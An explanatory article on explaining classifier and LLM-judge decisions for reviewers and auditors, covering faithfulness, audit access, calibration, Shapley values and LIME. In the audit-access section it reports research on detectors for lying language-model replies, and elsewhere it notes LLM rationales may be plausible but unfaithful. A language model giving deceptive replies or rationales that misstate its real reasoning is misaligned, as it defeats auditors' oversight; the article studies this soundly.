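# Explaining the Decisions of Classifiers and Language Models for Audit

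## Why would a reviewer want an automated decision explained?

Many organisations let software make the first decision about a piece of text. A platform flags messages that may break its rules, an airline sorts incident reports into categories, and a lender scores applications. People then have to check some of these decisions, and to do so they usually want to know why the software made them. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field of research that tries to provide these explanations, in the form of numbers, highlighted words or written sentences that give a person some idea of why a model produced its output.

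A reviewer checks individual decisions, each about one report or message. An auditor (a person or an institution) examines how a system decides across many cases. Both may see the same explanation, but they want it for different reasons, and an explanation that serves the reviewer well can be useless to the auditor.

### Two kinds of system and one report

A small classifier learns from labelled examples to assign labels from a fixed set. The simplest kind is logistic regression, which gives each input feature, such as a word, a weight and adds the weights up. Larger kinds include gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, and text encoders, which are neural networks of modest size. The classifier produces a per-label score, a separate number between 0 and 1 for each label, so one report can score high on several labels or on none. The score can come with a feature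 attribution, a number for each feature measuring how much that feature raised or lowered the score.

An LLM judge is a large language model given a written policy or rubric and asked for a label or grade. It returns a verdict in words and, on request, a rationale, which is its written reason for that verdict. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes two written forms of explanation, the free-text reason and the chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning the model produces before its answer. Sun's third form, the highlight explanation, marks and scores the input words that mattered. Researchers have lately adapted highlighting methods to large language models too, so these models' decisions can be explained with scores as well as prose.

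In an invented example, an aircraft maintenance report reads "Hydraulic pump replaced, no injury". The possible labels are equipment fault, procedural error and injury. A small classifier that works on single words, here including "injury", scores the injury label at 0.60 and flags the report for it. An LLM judge does not apply the label and writes that nobody was hurt. The judge is clearly right, but how useful each system's explanation is remains less clear and depends on who is asking.

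### Three uses of an explanation

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) argues that an explanation is valuable only to the extent that it improves performance on a stated decision task. Stating the task means specifying what is unknown, what the person can do and how the result is scored. In the paper's medical example, the unknown is whether a patient has a disease, the physician chooses whether to take a biopsy, and the invasive procedure is worthwhile only if the disease is present. In its auditing example, the unknown is which flaw in the training data caused a language model's unwanted behavior, and the researcher scores only by naming the right flaw. An explanation that helps a physician decide on a biopsy won't necessarily help a researcher find that flaw.

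CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, lists five purposes for explanations and four audiences: data science teams, human operators, people affected by a decision, and the regulators, judges and auditors who examine it. For decisions about text, the purposes reduce, with some loss, to checking one decision, finding a systematic fault, and telling the person affected by a decision what influenced it.

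The reviewer who checks the hydraulic report wants to know whether the injury label belongs on it. The report itself contains the evidence to settle this, so the explanation only has to point to the right words and show roughly how sure the system was. If the display highlights "injury", the reviewer sees the "no" in front of it and removes the flag. Brevity matters a lot in this work. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a layperson using a decision aid may accept a somewhat less accurate explanation of the model if it is compact, while an engineer debugging the model might not.

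The argument for showing explanations to reviewers rests on human limits. People skim, and they have a queue to get through, so a highlight may take them to a fact they would otherwise have missed. Guo and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational reviewer who already has the input and the model's output would gain nothing from the explanation. Software computes the explanation from those two things, so it cannot add any information about the case.

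To find a systematic fault, a reviewer needs instead to learn how the model reaches its verdicts. Two classifiers can give the same verdict on the hydraulic report for different reasons. One may rely on the word "injury" wherever it appears, while another may have learned an accidental association with "pump". An explanation might help the reviewer tell them apart, which the report and verdict alone cannot do. *XAudit* (2022), a theoretical study, examines this problem for simple models. Its auditor queries a linear classifier or a decision tree to learn whether the output is sensitive to a particular feature, and the study compares how many queries this takes with and without explanations. Counterfactual explanations, which give a changed input that would have led to a different output, were extremely helpful, and in the experiments explanations significantly reduced the number of queries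 in the average case.

Even so, one explained report can only raise a suspicion. To show that the classifier regularly mistakes "no injury" for an injury, the auditor needs many reports that contain the phrase, others that describe real injuries, and a count of how often the flag is wrong in each group.

CERRE distinguishes local explanations, which concern one particular output, from global explanations, which concern how the system as a whole functions. The highlighted word on the hydraulic report is a local explanation, while a list of every word in the classifier's vocabulary, each with its weight, is a global one. The LLM judge's remark that nobody was hurt is also local, and it has no ready global counterpart. The rubric doesn't fill that role because it describes how its owner wants the LLM judge to decide, which may not be how it does decide. Auditors can try to build a global picture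 by collecting many local explanations and looking for a pattern, but this works only if the local explanations describe the model accurately.

The person affected by a decision has different reasons for wanting an explanation. Suppose an injury flag starts an inquiry into the mechanic's shift. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a paper on European data protection law, lists what someone in the mechanic's position might hope to get from an explanation: an understanding of the decision, grounds to contest it, and a way to act differently and get a better result next time. A member of the public in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of attitudes to automated decisions, said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Some participants were more interested in improving than in appealing, and wanted to know the specific things to work on.

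The full list of word weights would help the mechanic little. A sentence such as "without the word 'injury', this report would not have been flagged" would help much more, provided it is true, because it identifies what mattered and gives the mechanic something to object to. *GFGE* (2026), which tries to bring XAI methods into one framework, makes the related point that neither a transparent model nor a plausible explanation automatically meets its recipient's need.

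### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the reasoning process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. "Nobody was hurt" is plausible because it is short, sensible and true of the report, but the sentence alone can't show whether it had anything to do with the LLM judge's verdict. The classifier's attribution puts a high number on the word "injury" in a report that rules injury out, which is a poor justification for the score but may be an entirely faithful account of how the classifier produced it.

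Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse how convincing an explanation is with how faithful it is to the model's reasoning. Their example is a court that sees a model's prediction about reoffending along with an explanation. If the court takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because legal consequences depend on it.

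People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning by reading it carefully. Anyone who already understood how the model reasoned would not need the explanation, so human judgement of an explanation's quality measures only its plausibility. Better decisions do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model decided.

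Jacovi and Goldberg argue in the same paper that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given model and type of input. They also hold that a claim that a model is interpretable by design should be tested like any other.

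How much faithfulness matters depends on who is using the explanation. Guo and colleagues count it among the proxy properties that researchers measure despite their weak connection to the purposes of explanations. This seems about right for the reviewer, who can check a claim such as "Nobody was hurt" against the report. If the claim is correct, it hardly matters how the LLM judge arrived at it. But an auditor who tallies a thousand rationales to find out how an LLM judge decides will learn only what it tends to write, unless the rationales are faithful. For the mechanic, an unfaithful reason is worse than none, because the appeal would challenge a reason that the decision wasn't based on. There is some cause for worry, since *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train large language models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

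The literature also uses "faithfulness" in another sense, which can mislead a newcomer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that work on hallucination often uses the word to mean that the output agrees with the user's input. "Nobody was hurt" is faithful in this sense because it agrees with "no injury", but that doesn't settle whether it is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

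### What an auditor gets to see

An auditor who wants to go beyond the explanations provided needs access to the system. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input). Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as training data, source code and the developer's test results.

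Each level gives a reviewer different information about a classifier than about a language model. The table's order, from outputs to inner layers, follows *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), and its details come from the maintenance case.

| What the auditor sees | Small classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The labels on the report | The verdict and the rationale |
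| Scores | A score for each label, such as 0.60 for injury | A probability for each word of the reply |
| Weights and inner layers | In logistic regression, one weight per word; in a neural network, layers of numbers | Layers of numbers, in far greater quantity |
| Surrounding material | Training examples, the cut-off for a flag | The prompt, the rubric, the model version |

A reviewer can have a model's weights and still lack an explanation of its decisions. Anyone can read the weights of a word-based logistic regression from a list, but CERRE remarks that the raw values in a neural network mean nothing to a reader, even in very basic examples.

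Researchers have long disagreed about how much access an audit requires. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and then inspecting every component. It argues that black-box access is the minimum, because the same training data or code can produce many different models, and only queries to the finished model show how it behaves. Those queries reveal nothing about what its developers intended, however. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that black-box access is not enough. A finite number of queries can show that a model has a fault but cannot show that it has none, and explanations based only on inputs and outputs often fail to identify what caused the output.

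Goyal and colleagues tested this argument experimentally and found that the answer depends on the auditor's question. They trained detectors with varying amounts of access, queries and computing capacity. The detectors first had to estimate how far apart a classifier's average predictions are for two groups of people. Access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries or a larger detector reduced it by as much as 0.10. Another task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Detectors that saw only predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries they had, but access to the raw score clearly improved the results, as did access to some of the hidden layers. These were small synthetic classifiers with five inputs, so the figures will not transfer to a real maintenance system, but the reason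 for them probably will. An auditor with enough outputs can estimate the gap between two averages, but can't use outputs alone to distinguish a swapped answer from a genuine one.

With language models, the task was to tell whether a reply was a lie. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the detection score by 0.13, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and each layer further in added 0.01 or less. Detectors with full access averaged 0.99 on the type of lie in their training data but only 0.67 on new types, which is a reason to doubt that white-box access can settle whether an LLM judge is honest.

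In practice, a reviewer's access tends to depend on who employs them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that outside researchers often have to query a deployed system like any other user, while internal teams may see everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists what a developer could share, including output probabilities, weights, test prompts, scoring rubrics and logs of model outputs. In the maintenance case, an airline that trains its own word-based classifier has all of its weights. If the airline rents the LLM judge from an outside developer, it has the prompt and rubric it wrote and the judge's replies, perhaps with some word probabilities. It may have little besides the judge's rationale to explain any single verdict.

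## What do per-label scores and feature weights show?

A multi-label logistic regression keeps a separate list of word weights for each label. To score a report for one label, the software starts with a fixed number, the intercept, and adds the weight of each listed word in the report. It then puts the sum z through the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a large positive sum gives a score close to 1, and a large negative sum gives one close to 0. If the score reaches a threshold, often 0.5, the software applies the label.

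### The injury label, worked through

For "Hydraulic pump replaced, no injury", the invented maintenance report, the sum for the injury label builds up like this:

| Item | Weight | Running sum | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| "hydraulic" | −0.1 | −2.1 | 0.11 |
| "pump" | −0.2 | −2.3 | 0.09 |
| "replaced" | 0 | −2.3 | 0.09 |
| "no" | −0.4 | −2.7 | 0.06 |
| "injury" | +3.1 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

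The score of 0.60 is above 0.5, so the report gets an injury flag. Without the word "injury", the sum would be −2.7 and the score 0.06. The equipment fault label has its own intercept and weights, so the same report might score 0.75 for that label.

The running sum is in log-odds. A score of 0.60 means odds of 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.4. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so "injury" multiplies the odds of the label by about 22, while "no" cuts them by a third. How much a weight changes the score depends on the rest of the sum. Here "injury" raises the score by 54 percentage points, from 0.06 to 0.60, but in a report whose other words summed to −5, it would raise the score by only 12.

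There is nothing else in the computation, so anyone can check it with a pocket calculator.

The table also shows that the model gives "no" the same −0.4 wherever it occurs, which offsets little of the +3.1 from "injury". A much larger negative weight on "no" would correct this report's score, but it would also lower the score of "No guard fitted, injury to left hand", which does describe an injury. Adding the phrase "no injury" as a separate feature would work better. With a weight of −3.5 on that phrase, the sum falls to −3.1 and the score to 0.04.

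### What the weights leave out

The −0.2 on "pump" means that the word went with slightly fewer injuries in the training reports after accounting for the other words, not that pumps protect mechanics. Mistaking such a pattern for a cause can be dangerous, and the best-known example comes from medicine.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project of the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One system learned rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death. This pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that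 used the rule to treat asthmatics as outpatients would have denied them the care that had lowered their risk.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while logistic regression scored 0.77. The project still chose logistic regression because its researchers couldn't tell what else the networks had learned, though they knew ways to correct the asthma pattern. The networks might have learned a similar pattern for pregnant patients, for example, if those patients had also received unusually aggressive treatment. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

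Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a generalized additive model. This kind of model has a curve for each feature, and a patient's score is the sum of the curves' heights at that patient's values; theirs also had a few terms for pairs of features. Asthma again appeared protective. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not recognised as problems. A doctor could see all three effects in the model but would need medical knowledge to suspect them, because the curve for asthma looks no different from one that describes a true cause. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under the usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide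 on treatment.

Weights are also harder to interpret when features occur together. Suppose "hydraulic" and "pump" almost always appear in the same reports. The training data then determine only the sum of their weights, −0.3, and weights of +1.0 and −1.3 would fit nearly as well as −0.1 and −0.2. A reviewer who saw +1.0 on "hydraulic" would conclude that hydraulic work is hazardous, although both models give almost every report the same score. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that correlated features can produce very different linear models that perform equally well. Penalizing large weights during training makes the choice more stable, but it doesn't make the chosen weights more correct than the alternatives. Adding a feature can also change the weights of related features. If the airline adds "no injury" to the list and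 retrains, the weights of "no" and "injury" will probably both move.

The weights also don't show whether the training labels were accurate. If a clerk had ticked "injury" on every report that contained the word, the model would learn to do the same, and it would score very well when tested against more of the clerk's labels. Even careful labeling can leave out disagreement. Three out of five inspectors might call a bruised thumb an injury, but a dataset with one label per report records only a yes or a no. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes such single-label datasets from those that keep the full distribution of human answers, a difference that matters when someone wants to interpret a score as a probability.

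### When does 0.60 mean 60%?

A logistic regression always produces a number that looks like a probability. Whether it behaves like one is a question about many reports at once. Suppose the airline takes 1,000 reports that played no part in training, has inspectors establish which ones describe a real injury, and groups the reports by score. These figures are invented:

| Injury score | Reports | Average score | Real injuries | Share |
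|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 700 | 0.04 | 28 | 4% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 120 | 0.20 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 80 | 0.40 | 20 | 25% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 60 | 0.60 | 24 | 40% |
| 0.7 and above | 40 | 0.85 | 26 | 65% |

In a well-calibrated model, the average score would match the share of real injuries in every row, but here it does so only in the top row. Of the 60 reports scored around 0.60, like the hydraulic one, 40% describe a real injury, so the model is overconfident in the score range where it flags reports.

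The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between score and share, weighting each row by its number of reports. Here it is only 0.038 because the 700 easy reports in the top row dominate the average. If each row counts equally, the average gap is 0.12. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, found this problem throughout multi-label classification, where most labels don't apply to most texts. To fix it, they group the cases where the classifier applies a label separately from those where it doesn't, and give both sides equal weight.

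They also warn against pooling the labels. Suppose the procedural error label's scores are too low, and 48 of its 60 reports scored around 0.60 are real errors. Together with the injury reports, that makes 72 of 120 labels right, which is exactly 60%. The system would pass the pooled check even though neither label is calibrated at that score. A reviewer sees one label's score at a time, so the airline needs one table per label.

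Training choices can make this worse. On a collection of about 800,000 news stories with 103 topic labels, Henning and colleagues measured an average error of 7.8 percentage points per label for a standard neural text encoder. A common way to stop a model from ignoring rare topics is to give their positive examples more weight, but this raised the error to 14.8 points, and to 20.4 on the rarest labels. A training method called focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples the model gets confidently right, lowered the error to 5.4 points without reducing accuracy.

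Calibration methods can also correct an existing model's scores without changing its weights. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by one number, fitted on labelled cases. With a temperature of 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also shift all scores up or down. Isotonic regression maps scores to probabilities using a step function that never decreases. Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive multiplier, keep the cases in the same order. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) accordingly treats the reliability of probabilities separately from ranking quality. A model can rank injuries above non-injuries nearly every time and still have badly inflated scores.

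Calibration matters most for setting the threshold. If a missed injury costs the airline four times as much as a needless flag, flagging a report is worthwhile whenever the true chance of an injury is above one in five. The table shows that reports scored between 0.1 and 0.3 describe injuries only 15% of the time, so the better threshold is nearer 0.30 than the 0.20 implied by taking the scores at face value. At 0.30 the airline flags 180 reports and catches 70 of the 116 injuries. At 0.50 it would flag 100 and catch 50.

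The procedural-error label needs its own threshold because its score table and the consequences of mislabeling are different. Henning and colleagues distinguish two reasons for moving away from 0.5. If a model is more accurate at another threshold, its scores are miscalibrated and the developer should rescale them. If the airline lowers the threshold for safety, it should leave the scores alone, so that 0.30 still means 30% even when it triggers a flag.

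### New kinds of text

A calibration table describes only the reports used to build it. If injuries become more common, but reports of injuries and of uneventful jobs read as they did before, all the scores will be too low. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives an example in which 20% of the training posts on a social media site were unsafe and the share later rises to 35%. The odds that a random post is unsafe rise from 0.25 to about 0.54, so the correction multiplies the odds behind every score by 2.15. This changes a score of 0.60 to 0.76.

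This correction is exact only if nothing but the proportions has changed, and it requires knowing the new proportion. Often the text itself changes. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested a text classifier on altered versions of its test items. Putting the text into capitals, as many technicians do, cut accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised the calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on the normal text lowered the error to 0.169, while one fitted on the capitalized text lowered it to 0.116, so the old correction achieved a bit under two thirds of the possible reduction. It helped less on a fine-tuned version of the same model, lowering the error from 0.202 to 0.160, compared with 0.091 for a new fit.

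Accuracy is a poor indicator of whether scores are still calibrated. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* cites earlier work in which calibration got worse on shifted data even where accuracy partly held up. An airline that opens a new maintenance base or changes its reporting form should therefore have inspectors label some of the new reports and rebuild the table. A small number of labels may be enough, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites a result in which 50 labelled examples from the new data recovered most of the lost calibration.

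### Scores from a model that writes its labels

An LLM judge writes its verdict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It doesn't compute a sum for each label, so a per-label score has to come from those probabilities or from asking the judge to write a number.

If the judge must pick exactly one label and each label starts with a different token, the first token's probabilities are enough to score the labels. But real labels can begin with the same token, as with a bank's labels "card_arrived" and "card_declined", an example from Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*. They arrange the labels as a tree of tokens and run the model along its branches to get a probability for each complete label.

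Lists of labels are harder to score because the same label can appear in different positions in different replies. Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, compared three ways to score them. They mainly studied LLaMA Guard, a family of language models that check messages and write "unsafe" followed by codes for the rules broken. With the maintenance report as the message, suppose the judge has a 0.80 probability of starting its list with "fault" and a 0.05 probability of starting it with "injury", and otherwise writes "none". If it starts with "fault", it adds "injury" with probability 0.10.

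- The conditional probability is the chance of the label at the point where the judge writes it, given everything before it. In the reply "fault, injury" it is 0.10 for injury.
- The joint probability is the chance of the whole reply up to and including the label, here 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08.
- The marginal probability adds up all the replies that contain the label. "Injury" first has 0.05 and "fault, injury" has 0.08, so the score is 0.13.

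The most likely reply to this report is "fault" alone, so the conditional and joint methods have no "injury" token from which to read a score. The marginal method still gives an injury score of 0.13, which a reviewer needs to set a low threshold for injuries. Its drawback is that the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length, so Praharaj and Kasundra search only part of the tree. They keep the most probable tokens at each step, drop any path whose probability falls below one in ten million, and cap the length. The resulting score is approximate and takes more computing than a single reply.

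Marginal scores ranked messages much better than conditional probabilities did. AUROC measures this as the chance that a random message that breaks a rule scores higher for that rule than a random message that doesn't. For LLaMA Guard 3, it rose from 0.777 to 0.906 on the researchers' own test set and from 0.640 to 0.805 on BeaverTails, a public benchmark. The labels improved less. The F1 score, which combines the share of applied labels that are correct with the share of true labels found, rose from 0.701 to 0.768 on the first set and from 0.418 to 0.449 on the second. A Llama model without special safety training also improved.

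Language models wrote the messages and checked the labels in the researchers' own test set, so the BeaverTails figures are probably the better guide to real use. More importantly, neither AUROC nor F1 measures calibration. Halving every score, for example, would leave AUROC unchanged. The study shows that marginal probabilities rank messages better, but not whether a score of 0.80 means an 80% chance that the label applies.

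Dhar and colleagues report that language models tend to be overconfident, and that well under 90% of the predictions they scored above 0.9 were right. Adding solved examples to the prompt usually made the models more accurate, but calibration error changed erratically and sometimes grew. The researchers' remedy is a small separate network that compares the model's predictions on those examples with the known answers to estimate how far to trust the next prediction. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, it reduced the average calibration error from 12.2% to 4.5%. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that two older methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, substantially improved scores taken from token probabilities in mathematical question answering. Henning and colleagues still call the calibration of language models an open challenge for texts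 with several labels.

### Moving a judge to a new task

An airline might fit a correction for its LLM judge on maintenance reports and then use the judge on cabin crew reports. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested how well such corrections work in a different domain. Their judges scored the correctness of answers from 0 to 1 in eight domains, including arithmetic, reading comprehension and computer code. In the main experiment, they fitted corrections for eight small open models in one domain and applied them in another, 448 times in all.

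A borrowed Platt correction made the scores worse than the raw ones in 34% of these moves, and a borrowed temperature did so in 13%. A temperature fitted on just 16 labelled cases from the new domain made them worse in only 9%. For four somewhat larger judges, whose raw scores were better, the borrowed Platt correction made scores worse in 55% of moves. It also made scores worse on average for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only commercial judge in the study, while a Platt correction fitted on 16 new labels improved them. A single commercial model is limited evidence, but its results are consistent with the others.

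The difference in accuracy between the old domain and the new one correlated only weakly with how well the borrowed Platt correction worked, so it is a poor warning sign. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and 0.09 when another model had written the answers. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain from unlabelled cases. They consider two domains that look identical, with every case at the same score, where the judge is right a quarter of the time in one and three quarters of the time in the other. Any single corrected score must be off by at least 0.25 in at least one of them.

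The size of the improvement deserves some suspicion, though. The study's main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's score and the outcome (1 or 0), with lower values being better. The eight small judges' raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414, whereas a judge that wrote 0.5 every time would get 0.25. The best correction brought the average down to about 0.243, so it mostly pulled overconfident scores towards the middle. The judges weren't very good at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.611, and temperature scaling can't change that.

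Improving a judge's probabilities can make its decisions worse if the threshold stays the same. When Afrin and Shihab kept the threshold at 0.5 and applied a Platt correction fitted on the other domains, the expected loss from decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728 because many scores fell below the threshold. Recalibrating a judge therefore requires resetting its thresholds. When prompted to write out a number, two of the eight judges failed to give a usable one in 14% and 21% of cases.

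### The case for readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should stop building models they can't read and then explaining them with a second, simpler model. If the second model always agreed with the first, it could replace the first, so it must sometimes disagree. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. A readable model avoids this problem because its computation is the explanation, as with the six lines of the injury sum.

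For structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of previous arrests, Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models are less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 factors, but three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well on data from one Florida county. Rudin expects this to happen often because a finite dataset usually allows many different models of nearly the same accuracy, and the more of these models there are, the more likely it is that one is simple. Rudin therefore proposes that regulators prohibit unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well.

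The pneumonia work mostly supports the argument. In the 2015 study, the readable additive model ranked patients slightly better than random forests, a less readable method that combines many decision trees. But on the 1990s dataset, the readable model scored 0.77 and the neural networks scored 0.86. The researchers chose the readable model because they thought the loss of accuracy was acceptable.

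The phrase "meaningful features" only partly fits text. Age means much the same thing in every patient's record, but the meaning of "no" depends on what follows it. Rudin grants that the choice of algorithm affects performance on raw data such as pixels and sound. Words fall between these two kinds of data, because people can read them individually but need the surrounding words to interpret them. The airline can add "no injury", "without injury", "nobody hurt" and "injuries: nil" to its list and still miss the next technician's phrasing. Neural text encoders handle such variation better, and a later section compares their accuracy with that of language models. The word list also grows to many thousands of entries. Each entry is readable, but nobody can keep the whole model in mind, and Rudin puts the number of things a person can handle at once at about seven.

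As a model grows, its individual decisions stay readable for longer than the model as a whole. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for hospital readmissions, with more than 4,000 terms, and found that usually fewer than 100 of them mattered for any one patient. The hydraulic report uses five weights however long the full list is. A reviewer can therefore still check one flag, but an auditor who wants to know how the model treats negation in general has much more to read.

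Rudin has an answer to this too, which is to build better features. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the data included free-text trouble tickets, and the most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful features that the team had constructed over several rounds of work. The airline could do the same by adding a box to its form for whether anyone was hurt. It should do so if it can, because that box would work better than any word list. A platform that checks its users' messages has no such form, but it could use a language model to read each message and fill in the boxes, and then a short, readable model to make the decision. The readable model's weights would show exactly how much "somebody was hurt: no" counted towards the decision, but it would be as hard as before to see how the language model arrived at "no".

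## How is a decision explained when the model cannot be read directly?

A neural text encoder turns each token into a vector of several hundred numbers and passes the vectors through layers in which every word can alter the effect of every other. These interactions let the encoder learn that "no" cancels "injury", but they leave it with no list of word weights where someone could look up what "no" contributed to a score. An LLM judge has the same problem on a larger scale.

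The usual way round this is to experiment. An analyst changes the input, runs the model again, records how the score moves, and condenses the results into one number per word. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods all end in the same form, a sum:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

Here z_i is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing, φ_i is that word's attribution, and φ₀ is a starting value. The result looks like the running sum of a logistic regression, but it describes only one report. Shapley values, LIME and Integrated Gradients are the three main ways to find the attributions.

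### Shapley values

Suppose the airline trains a text encoder and runs it on four versions of the hydraulic report. "Hydraulic pump replaced" stays in place each time, while "no" and "injury" come and go. The scores are invented:

| Words kept | Injury score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| "injury" only | 0.80 |
| "no" only | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.15 |

The effect of "injury" on the score depends on whether "no" is already present. Adding "injury" first raises the score from 0.10 to 0.80, a gain of 0.70. Adding it after "no" raises the score from 0.08 to 0.15, a gain of 0.07. Neither order is preferable, so the Shapley value is the average of the two gains, +0.385. For "no", the changes are −0.02 when it is added first and −0.65 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is −0.335.

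The two attributions sum to +0.05, the difference between the full score of 0.15 and the starting score of 0.10. Each word has a large effect, but the effects nearly cancel, so an analyst who deleted both words together would see the score barely move and might conclude that the encoder had not used them. Deleting one word at a time would also mislead, because removing "injury" from the full report lowers the score by just 0.07.

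With more words, the same averaging runs over every possible order. Write v(S) for the score when only the words in the set S are present. The attribution of word i is then

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S ranges over all sets of words that leave out i. The second bracket is what i adds to the words in S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly those words come before i. The rule dates from 1953, when the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it for dividing the winnings of a game among cooperating players.

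The number of versions to score doubles with each extra word or feature. Two words give four versions and 21 features give more than two million, so software usually samples some of the orders in which features can be added and averages over those. SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's name for Shapley values applied to models in this way.

SHAP values are simpler to calculate for a linear model if the analyst treats the words as independent. A word's SHAP value is then its weight times the difference between its input value in this report (1 if present, 0 if absent) and its average input value. In the logistic regression described earlier, "injury" had a weight of +3.1. If one report in ten contains the word, its SHAP value in log-odds is 3.1 × 0.9 = +2.79 where it appears and 3.1 × (−0.1) = −0.31 where it does not. A SHAP display can therefore show a nonzero value for an absent word, which surprises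 people who expect the display to repeat the model's weights.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different route. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), fits a small linear model to the behavior of the large one near a single input. For text it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the report, each with a random selection of words deleted.
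2. Run the model on every copy and keep the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Choose a limited number of words, K, and fit a linear model to the scores using only those words. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The fit minimizes Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the model's score for copy z, g(z) is the linear model's prediction and π(z) is the copy's weight. Ribeiro and colleagues set π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is a width the analyst chooses.

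The four scores above are enough for a small example of LIME. Suppose the weight halves with each deleted word, so the full report has weight 1, the versions with one word missing have weight 0.5 and the version with neither has weight 0.25. The best-fitting line starts at 0.38 and gives +0.28 to "injury" and −0.44 to "no". Here the more influential word is "no", whereas the Shapley values gave "injury". The arithmetic is correct in both cases. The results differ because LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, where "no" has its biggest effect.

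The line is also a rough fit. It predicts 0.22 for the full report, where the encoder gives 0.15, and −0.06 for "no" alone, which isn't a possible probability. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses fitting the line to log-odds instead, which can take any value. The coefficients then describe changes in log-odds, which are harder for a reader to relate to the score on the screen.

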